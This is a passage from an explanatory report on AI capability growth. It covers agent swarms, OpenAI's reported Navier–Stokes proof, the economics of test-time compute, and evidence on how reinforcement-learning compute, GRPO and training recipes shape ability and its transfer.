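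Teams of agents sometimes save money as well as time. Doubleword, a company that sells access to models, set agents to read through a large collection of files. A single agent had to feed its whole transcript back into the model at every step, and Doubleword projected that the full job would cost about $1,800. A swarm that gave each file to one worker did it for $6.70. The comparison comes from a vendor and favors the swarm, since the files could be read separately and the single agent used its memory badly. Doubleword also cites the Chinese company Moonshot, which trained its Kimi K2.5 model to delegate work. Moonshot reported that a swarm was 4.5 times as fast as one agent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and scored 17.8 points higher. Ord also thinks swarms may become competitive once a lone agent would fill its context window many times, because at that point both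 are working from summaries.

Large teams of agents have been less impressive at finding new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote studies, reviewed each other's work and exchanged around 9,500 messages. The agents reliably caught errors when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. Their research was open-ended, with no single statement to prove, so the experiment is better evidence about teams without a clear target than about teams in general. The most famous swarm of 2026, by contrast, had a very clear target. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam also doubts that swarms will bring dramatic gains.

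### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to whoever settles whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents settled the question.

On September 1, 2026, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the institute's prize problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few easier questions. The agents ran on an internal model that was still in training but already well ahead of the company's GPT-6 Astra. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents surprised the company by settling, in about 50 hours, a related question about frictionless fluids, which obey the Euler equations.

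OpenAI then moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used the company's coding tool to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the others. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The work on this one problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

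Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about a century of continuous work by one agent. If Ord's rule held at that scale, which is a large extrapolation, one agent would have needed between ten months and six years to match what the team did in 88 hours.

The problem had been open for about 90 years and was solved in four days, but the amount of compute was only part of the reason for this jump. OpenAI also reports a "step change" in the new model's performance. The Euler result supports this, since it took around 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the later effort. OpenAI has published no comparison with a smaller team or an older model, so outsiders can't work out how much the 10,000 agents added.

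People had also done much of the work. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had developed a way to build a breakdown out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had made it work for the Euler equations with a rough outside force on the fluid. The prize problem requires a smooth force, and the agents closed that gap. In the formula, the two mathematicians had raised $p$ from close to zero to a value high enough for the agents to succeed with a few million dollars.

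OpenAI's lead from extra compute was also short. Quanta Magazine reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with several AI models, had a verified proof for the forced Euler equations by August 22, along with an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. In November they released a proof of breakdown with no outside force, which Terence Tao described in a post that month. The swarm was years ahead of what mathematicians could do without AI, but probably only months ahead of what a pair of them could do with it.

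OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion tokens in all during the same effort, but the company announced no solution to any other prize problem. It had cut those attempts short, so this is weak evidence that the other problems were out of reach. The result is consistent with the table above, in which a given budget is enough to solve the problems that are nearly within reach but produces no visible progress on the rest.

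### Reaching an ability early

If a developer spends 10,000 times the usual amount on one problem and solves it, the developer gets an answer that everyone else would have had to wait for. But the next problem of equal difficulty will cost just as much, and the model's ordinary users are no better off. Ability has risen in a lasting way only when people can get the better results at an ordinary price.

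Ord told 80,000 Hours that an AI that did human-level work for a dollar an hour would change the economy at once. But if developers reached that level by scaling up test-time compute instead of pretraining, he said, the AI might cost $10,000 an hour and change very little at first. Its effect on society would then depend on how quickly the price fell, not on when the developer switched it on.

This gives a rough way to convert extra spending into years of progress. If the price of a given result falls tenfold a year, paying 10,000 times the going rate brings the result forward by four years. That could look like a jump of up to four years on a chart of the best result at any price, but there would be no jump on a chart of what a fixed sum can buy. Such a jump is also hard to repeat. Increasing the Navier–Stokes bill another 10,000-fold would bring it to tens of billions of dollars for one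 problem, and even to stay four years ahead, a developer has to keep paying the premium on every task.

Early and expensive access can even make an ability arrive more gradually. Researchers can study a $10,000-an-hour system, and governments can prepare for it, before anyone can afford to run a million copies, but only if the developer tells them about it. OpenAI announced its proof within days, but a company that used the same compute to find flaws in other people's software would have no such incentive to disclose it.

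Some answers only need to be found once, so the distinction between early and lasting gains doesn't apply to them. A proof, a drug design or a working attack on a computer network can be reused without repeating the computation that produced it. Labs also train their next models on checked answers, so that those models can produce similar results with less compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, therefore separates test-time compute that serves customers from test-time compute that a lab uses to train its own models, and argues that the consequences for governance depend heavily on which of the two grows. A better training method would be the most valuable answer, since labs could use it for every later model.

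## How ability grows with reinforcement learning compute

RL uses compute once, during training, whereas longer thinking uses extra compute on every query. Once RL has raised a model's success rate, everyone who uses the model benefits, so if more RL compute raised ability abruptly, the gain would last.

### One training step

Several labs train reasoning models with variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. As in the earlier example about the divisors of 360, the model writes a group of attempts at one problem and a program gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

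$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result, $a_i$, is the attempt's advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make every token more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in attempts with a negative advantage.

If three of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

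The algorithm also limits the size of each change. It divides each token's probability under the adjusted model by its probability under the model that generated the attempt. It typically stops raising a token's probability once this ratio passes 1.2, and stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8.

*DRIFT* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it can't identify which tokens led to the result. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too.

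### Choosing how hard the tasks are

A group teaches the model nothing if its attempts all fail or all succeed, because every advantage is then zero. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. For groups of 16:

| Success rate on the problem | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
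| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | ~100% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

A model trained only on problems it solves 0.1% of the time would learn nothing from more than 98% of its groups of attempts. As the model improves, some problems that were too hard become useful and others become too easy, so developers need a steady supply of tasks close to its current level.

The spread of problem difficulty in the training set can also determine whether learning is smooth. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified model mathematically and trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the training set contained a gradual range of lengths, the models learned the short problems first, and each length they learned helped them learn slightly longer ones. When there were large gaps between the lengths,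 scores on the longer problems stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, or never rose.

So RL can produce a sudden gain, at least in a single skill. Developers can make the gain more gradual by adding tasks of intermediate difficulty, if they know where the gap in difficulty is. A jump in general ability would still require many skills to improve suddenly at the same time.

### A curve with a ceiling

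In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to measure how results grow with RL compute. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 maths problems. A standard training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. Every 100 steps, they measured the model's average success rate on 1,000 problems held out of training.

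They tested design choices in runs of up to about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then checked each choice again in runs of 16,000. After an initial phase of fast improvement, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the success rate after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 0.2, has a ceiling of 0.7 and reaches its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours:

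| GPU-hours | Success rate if B = 1 | Success rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With $B = 1$, the first two tenfold increases add 20 points each and the third adds only about 4.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and later scores stayed close to it as the run continued to 100,000. The sigmoid put the ceiling at 0.645, while a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, put it at 1.0 when fitted to the same data. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, a sigmoid fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted scores well up to 45,000.

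### Whether the steep part is a jump

The steep middle of the curve is partly an effect of the logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the example with $B = 1$ is steepest at the start, where the first 10,000 GPU-hours add 25 points and the next 10,000 add 8. With $B = 2$, the curve starts slowly even on a linear axis and is steepest at just under 6,000 GPU-hours. Reaching 90% of the total gain takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute as reaching 10%, which is 81 times as much when $B = 1$ and 9 times as much when $B = 2$.

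In the 100,000-hour run, $B$ was 1.7, so that part of the gain came between roughly 3,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours. A lab with 10,000 chips could use that much compute in under four hours. But outsiders see only the finished model, so the jump they see is the difference between that model and the previous one.

The first model to get serious RL training can therefore make most of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$ in a single release. After that, more compute with the same recipe adds less and less. A second jump would need a higher ceiling. The curve also shows the success rate on problems like those in training, which can rise more sharply than the underlying skill.

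### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the recipe and the model. Labs often generate attempts with one program and train on them with another, and the two programs round numbers slightly differently, which distorts the probability ratios that the algorithm relies on. Khatri and colleagues addressed this by doing the model's last calculation more precisely, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, one of the biggest improvements they found. Replacing the clipped objective with newer formulas also raised the ceiling substantially.

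Other changes use more compute. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 raised ScaleRL's ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, as did increasing the batch from 768 attempts to 2,048. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by up to about 0.02, so these two gains are modest. The larger Llama-4 Scout had a ceiling of 0.71 and surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

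Longer attempts and larger batches both slowed early progress, moving the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,000. A lab that compared recipes only in short runs would have rejected both. This is one way a large run could surprise its planners.

However, when Khatri and colleagues took the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, the ceiling barely moved. Most choices affected only how fast the model approached it. Several of the fixes seem to prevent the same instabilities, so once most of them are in place, removing any one has little effect. The large early gains came from repairing weak recipes, and a lab that already has a good recipe can't expect many more gains like them. A new kind of training could still have a much higher ceiling, because $A$ is the limit of one recipe, not of RL in general.

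### How far the curves can be trusted

Most training runs end long before their results level off, which makes the ceiling impossible to estimate reliably. For this reason, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used a simpler log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, $b$:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b \log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

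Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate at some reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The law is a straight-line approximation to part of the sigmoid, and the two are almost identical over a small range of compute. A line tangent to the $B = 1$ example at 10,000 GPU-hours rises by 29 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. At 20,000 GPU-hours, the line gives 53.7% and the sigmoid 53.3%, but at 100,000 they give 74% and 65%. At a million, the line gives an impossible success rate of 103%.

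Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws on a model with 14 billion parameters. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps and tested them up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. After step 200, a run on maths problems alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that mixed maths and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicts. Nobody could have told from the first 200 steps which run would slow down, because both laws fitted those steps almost perfectly. The laws' predictions were much less reliable on coding and planning tests than on maths.

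These tests on language models extrapolated to only two or three times the compute used for fitting. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolated to ten or a hundred times, in settings that included Craftax, a survival game. Its fitted laws were accurate, but in Craftax the best result for a given amount of compute didn't follow a single log-linear law throughout training. The study argues that an arbitrary environment need not have such a law. In RL, the data change as the agent improves, whereas a language model in pretraining learns from a fixed body of text.

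A game agent is only a rough guide to a language model, but labs do increase RL compute by large factors. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1. No one has tested the published curves over steps of that size, so an early ceiling and a sudden improvement in the next model both remain possible.

Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from RL. Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess games and then on chess puzzles, with 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Models with more pretraining started higher and also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on maths. Better pretraining could therefore cause a trend break by making every later increase in RL more productive. However, the gain per tenfold increase rose gradually, roughly in line with the logarithm of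 the amount of pretraining text.

### Information per unit of compute

Ord has a more basic reason to doubt that RL will scale well. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), he estimates how much information a model can learn from during training. In pretraining, each token provides up to 16 bits at first and about 3 once the model predicts text well. In RL, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token attempt, and a hundred times less for an agent that writes a million tokens per task. Ord estimates that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

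A result provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. It is also 0.08 at 99%. Ord notes that this could make it expensive to train a competent model to the reliability that many practical uses require.

By this measure, the 768,000 rewards from a thousand steps of Khatri and colleagues' standard setup hold at most 96 kilobytes of information. Yet RL often turns a model that can barely do a task into one that almost always succeeds within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). The essay's explanation is that every reward bears on whether the model can complete the task, while most of what a model learns by predicting text does not. As evidence, the essay points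 out that training a model to predict its own successful attempts, token by token, provides far more bits but works less well than RL.

Experiments support the idea that a small change to a model can be enough to reproduce gains from RL. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) added new parameters, less than 0.5% of the total, to ordinary models and trained these parameters so that the models imitated versions that had been through RL. After training on only 100 problems, the models matched the RL-trained versions on two maths tests. Both tests are fairly easy by current standards, and harder skills may need larger changes.

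Counting one bit per attempt may also understate what the model absorbs, because the algorithm reinforces the whole text of a successful attempt. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much information about specific training answers a model stored while learning to add numbers. The model stored about 58 bits more than in control runs when trained with GRPO, and about 193 more when trained on worked answers in the ordinary way. This gap is much smaller than a thousandfold, but the comparison is per training run rather than per unit of compute, and the model could already do most of the sums.

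These replies explain why RL works, but they don't show that it can teach everything. The 2026 essay on RL's inefficiency agrees with Ord that RL provides few bits, and concludes that it can only make changes that are small relative to what the base model already knows. Ord says that his figures are upper limits on learning and that the value of each bit varies. He suspects that the shortage of bits will reduce how broadly models learn more than how deeply they learn the areas they train on.

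RL's inefficiency matters less for jumps than its size suggests. If RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve of ability against compute, plotted on a logarithmic compute axis, shifts to the right but keeps its shape. Gains slow down only if the inefficiency grows, which happens when harder tasks need longer attempts. For example, if the length of an attempt rises in proportion to the number of training steps so far, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

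By the same reasoning, a method that learned ten times as much from each attempt would move the curve to the left, as if the lab had suddenly acquired ten times the compute. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tries to do this with feedback such as error messages. The model uses the feedback to work out how it should have answered, then trains itself to answer that way without the feedback. The method needed fewer attempts than GRPO on reasoning tasks, and its advantage grew with model size, but it could do worse on weak models. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) tested similar methods on long coding tasks, where a few decisions determine success, and found that most of the extra information concerned tokens that didn't matter. So the approach may help least on long agent tasks, where the shortage of information is worst.

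### Better environments

A lab can also get more from its compute by training on better tasks. In 2025, some people in the field argued that labs had used poor environments because good ones were hard to obtain quickly, and that ability would jump once labs had them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued against this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*.

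Greenblatt thinks that labs had already been improving their environments, and that this produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. The trend therefore already includes such improvements. A steady trend is made up of many hard-won advances, each of which can look like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and progress would have slowed without them. Better environments would have to be a much bigger advance than these to push progress far above the trend. Labs that spend more on environments also have to take people and money from other work that may be almost as useful.

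Greenblatt also expected the improvement to take time. A billion dollars would buy a million training environments at $1,000 each, but people would have to build and check them. Another theory was that labs had been making mistakes in their training runs, and that fixing them would cause a sudden jump in ability. Greenblatt replied that even a fourfold gain in effective compute equals only about half a year of progress.

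The argument explains why a typical advance doesn't break the trend, but it can't rule out an unusually large one. The trend is also only a few years old, so it is a poor guide to how large advances can get. Greenblatt accepts that exceptions happen and counts perhaps two massive ones in about 20 years (deep learning at scale and large-scale generative pretraining), which suggests roughly one per decade.

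An average can also hide jumps in particular skills. Labs have had far better environments for code than for visual computer use, where time horizons are much shorter. If a lab suddenly obtained a large set of well-graded visual tasks, including the intermediate ones that Huang and colleagues found so important, that skill might improve very fast, but a general index would rise much less. The argument about trends is therefore more convincing for overall ability than for any one skill.

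In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that several new models had exceeded his expectations and that he now thought RL worked better than he had believed. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but he now estimated about 20 times. He also expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, after previously expecting a slowdown.

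This only partly undermines his earlier argument, because he attributes the surprise mainly to some tasks being easy to check, not to better environments. He says labs can easily train on these tasks, and an agent working on one can write its own tests and keep fixing its mistakes until the tests pass. Once an agent can recover from most of its errors, a longer task mainly requires more of the same work, so each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. Growth of that kind would break the trend without any single large advance in training.

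## Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities and how far they spread

If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, RL may only need to make that rare solution common. If this is all RL does, it can't take a model beyond what the base model can already do occasionally. RL could still produce one large gain by making those rare successes reliable, but further gains would require better pretraining. If RL can also build skills that the base model lacks, progress could be faster and go further.

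### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their RL-trained versions over up to 1,024 attempts at the same problems. If RL teaches new skills, the trained model should solve problems that the base model keeps failing. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the problems covered maths, code and visual reasoning.

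The trained models did much better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before RL) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
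| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After RL training, the single-attempt score nearly tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by five percentage points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, a base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Some of the base models' successes after many attempts might be lucky guesses, since the maths grader checks only the final answer. So Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right. The pattern also held for code, where guessing almost never works.

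By contrast, a small model trained to imitate the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So the small model could learn more than RL on its own attempts had taught it.

Even this pessimistic result leaves room for a large gain. The base model in the table could solve 69% of the problems in 256 attempts but only 10% in a single attempt, and RL closed less than a third of that gap. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and all of them left a gap of more than 40 points. An algorithm that closed the gap would look like a breakthrough, but that gain could happen only once per base model.

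These models were small, trained for a few hundred steps, and answered without tools. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or agents that learn from repeated interaction with an environment, might get past the ceiling. They also noted that picking tokens at random would eventually solve any problem, so such a ceiling is meaningful only for a practical number of attempts.

### Skills that base models lack

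NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) ran RL for much longer than usual and came to the opposite conclusion. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's gains beyond the base model came on tasks where that model had done poorly, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters. Sun and colleagues thought the evidence was hard to interpret because such projects train on large mixtures of problems, so they built a cleaner test.

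The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.02%.

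The model learned nothing from ordinary RL because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps, then levelled off with almost no program fully correct. When they switched back to rewarding only perfect programs, the success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

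That is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what the base model can do in a few hundred tries. But the recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and stalled, and the model never wrote a correct program. Practice on other puzzles could replace the partial credit only if those puzzles had a similar structure. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model well, but equally difficult ones about comparing numbers did not.

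Other experiments also found gains that persist when models are allowed many attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent in three rounds of RL, and its best result in two attempts then beat the original model's best in 16. *h1* (2025) chained short school maths problems into longer ones and trained a model on progressively longer chains. The model beat its starting version, even with 128 attempts, on chains longer than any in its training. RL on the short problems alone did not produce this advantage.

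Two studies help explain why the results conflict. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had covered little of the task and the RL problems were slightly too hard for the model. Yue and colleagues had mostly tested standard maths and code, which pretraining covers heavily. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that RL could teach a model new combinations of skills if it already had each skill separately. If the model had memorised the combined task, the version without RL caught up within 32 attempts.

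The effect of RL also depends on the training that comes before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to partly pretrained models raised their school maths scores, both when they had one attempt at each problem and when they had 32. When the models first learned from worked solutions, RL only increased how often they produced solutions they could already find.

### Why a skill can stay flat and then rise

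Sun and colleagues' success rate stayed flat and then shot up because the reward depends on getting everything right. Suppose a problem has $L$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. In the simplified model that Huang and colleagues analysed, the push that training gives to the skill is roughly proportional to

$$p^L(1-p).$$

The first factor is the chance of getting every step right, because there is no useful reward otherwise. The second is how much room is left for improvement. The table compares problems of 5 and 50 steps that use the same skill.

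| Success on each step | Push from 5-step problems | Push from 50-step problems | Success on 50-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.066 | 0.000003 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.059 | 0.0005 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.039 | 0.004 | 8% |
| 98% | 0.018 | 0.007 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.006 | 61% |

A model that starts at 80% accuracy per step and trains only on 50-step problems hardly learns. At 95%, the training signal is more than a thousand times as strong. If the training set also contains 5-step problems, training on them improves the model's accuracy per step while its score on the long problems is still close to zero. The model then seems to master the long problems all at once.

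A small difference in starting ability can decide whether a model learns a skill through RL. Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply. Its accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but was still zero after 1,000 steps when it trained only on five-digit numbers. A newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers, and the skill carried over to numbers of up to nine digits. So a modest improvement in pretraining could suddenly allow the same RL training to teach a skill that it had failed to teach the previous model.

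Developers can't easily predict such a rise, because partial credit increased modestly at first both on the Manufactoria puzzles that the model eventually mastered and on those it never solved. A developer who stops a run after 400 flat steps may miss a skill that was about to appear, or may save a lot of money on a run that would never have produced it.

### What averaging does to sudden gains

Many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposed this for pretraining, where a model might acquire separate skills one after another, from the most commonly used to the rarest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the loss after an amount of training $s$ as approximately

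$$\text{loss}(s) \approx \sum_{i \,\text{not yet learned}} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is how often the text requires skill $i$. Every time the model learns a skill, one term disappears. If there are many skills and most are rare, each disappearance is too small to notice. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* concedes that a single smooth process might explain the same curves more simply.

RL could work the same way, but averaging hides sudden gains only when they happen at different times.

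ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) shows that uneven progress on single tasks can average out to a predictable curve. Five leading models each worked on 134 long tasks, including scientific research, software and games, for 12 hours at a time, and could use feedback to improve their work. Progress on single tasks included long plateaus, abrupt breakthroughs and occasional setbacks, but each model's average over all 134 tasks followed an S-shaped curve almost perfectly. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the run with a typical error of under one point. The fit was worse when the researchers averaged over fewer tasks. The models' parameters didn't change during these runs, so this is only indirect evidence about RL.

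Some apparent leaps also come from small improvements. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model failed 83 runs on a software test before RL, but the median failed run had already passed 86% of the checks for the requested change. Passing the remaining checks turns a failure into a success, so a modest improvement can make many more tasks succeed. RL also cut the agent's median number of steps from 150 to 98, which suggests that it took fewer unnecessary steps.

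Many skills could still improve at once if they all depended on a shared one, such as noticing and correcting mistakes. If that shared skill barely improved for a long time and then rose steeply, scores on very different tasks could rise with it. The experiments with Manufactoria and multiplication show that a single skill can improve this way, but the skills they tested were narrow.

### Where the dispute stands

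In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported both outcomes from the same training run. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 maths problems and then gave it 1,024 attempts at each test problem:

| Test | 1 attempt, before RL | 1 attempt, after RL | 1,024 attempts, before RL | 1,024 attempts, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 16% | 33% | 90% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 12% | 24% | 77% | 83% |
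| CodeContests (programming) | 20% | 26% | 63% | 64% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 4% | 10% | 34% | 51% |

The changes on the two AIME exams at 1,024 attempts are probably noise. Each comes from two problems out of 30, and of the two problems lost after RL, the base model had solved one only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. The gain on BoxNet, where the model plans how to move boxes to their targets, is more substantial. With 5,000 coding problems added to the training set, the BoxNet score at 1,024 attempts rose further, to 67%, but the CodeContests score fell to 60%.

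Training can greatly raise or lower a model's success rate on individual problems. After Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same maths problems, its successes on one BoxNet problem rose from 0 to 749 in 1,024 attempts. Before RL on maths and code, the Qwen model had solved one programming problem 375 times, at least once with an efficient method based on sorting. Afterwards it never solved the problem, because every program it wrote was too slow.

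The BoxNet gain is not necessarily a new ability, according to Cheng and colleagues' analysis. Even a large gain at 1,024 attempts could come from existing solutions that were extremely rare. For example, a base model that uses the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024. If RL raises the frequency to once in 100, the model is almost certain to solve the problem within 1,024 attempts, although RL has created no new strategy.

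The researchers also used an AI model to classify the strategies in 16 answers per question. The trained model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, down from 3.2 for the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that never appeared in the base model's 16. This doesn't settle whether training created new strategies either, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

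For forecasting, it makes little difference whether the base model's chance of success was one in a billion or exactly zero. No one could have found the solution by running the base model repeatedly in either case, so if RL makes it routine, users have gained an ability. It matters more which solutions RL can reach with a practical amount of training. The experiments suggest that RL can go well beyond what the base model solves in a few hundred attempts when the component skills are present and training includes easier problems or partial credit. Without those conditions, it often stalls. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when their attempts earn rewards.

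Most systems so far seem to have strengthened abilities the base model already had rather than created new ones. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, found that only about a third of the work it examined explicitly reported that trained models solved more problems when given many attempts. So the base model's abilities do limit much of current practice, but that limit depends on the training recipe and rises when pretraining supplies better component skills.

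### How far the gains spread

RL works best where a program can check the answers, which isn't possible for most valuable work. If training on maths and code also made models better at law, management and scientific judgment, a jump in maths and coding ability would extend to those fields too.

Cheng and colleagues' results give little support for that. After RL on maths alone, the Qwen model improved on 8 of 14 tests outside maths and got worse on the other 6. Gemma, trained on the same problems, improved on 4 and got worse on 10. On a planning test, Qwen rose from 54% to 66% while Gemma fell from 69% to 65%. On a test of following precise instructions, Qwen fell from 66% to 60%.

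Some of these losses look more like bad habits than lost ability. In one tool-use test, the Qwen model first made the right request, as it had before RL. It then invented further conversation and repeated the request, so the grader marked it wrong. Developers can often fix such habits by adding suitable tasks to the training mixture, which the experiment didn't do. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of maths training alone than about a commercial model trained on many kinds of work.

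Sun and colleagues measured transfer within a single field. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and its success rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. They then tested it on problems that differed from the training set in various ways:

| Test problems | Success rate after RL |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
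| Hardest | under 10% |
| New combinations of practised skills | 60–70% |
| Unusual motion that needs a new idea | close to 0% |

The gains spread to nearby problems and to new combinations of known skills, which is useful because a lot of work consists of such combinations. They shrank quickly as problems got harder, and the training didn't produce new ideas. It lasted only 300 steps on a small model, so gains from larger runs may spread further. Still, a sudden gain in one kind of program doesn't have to bring a gain in everything related to it.

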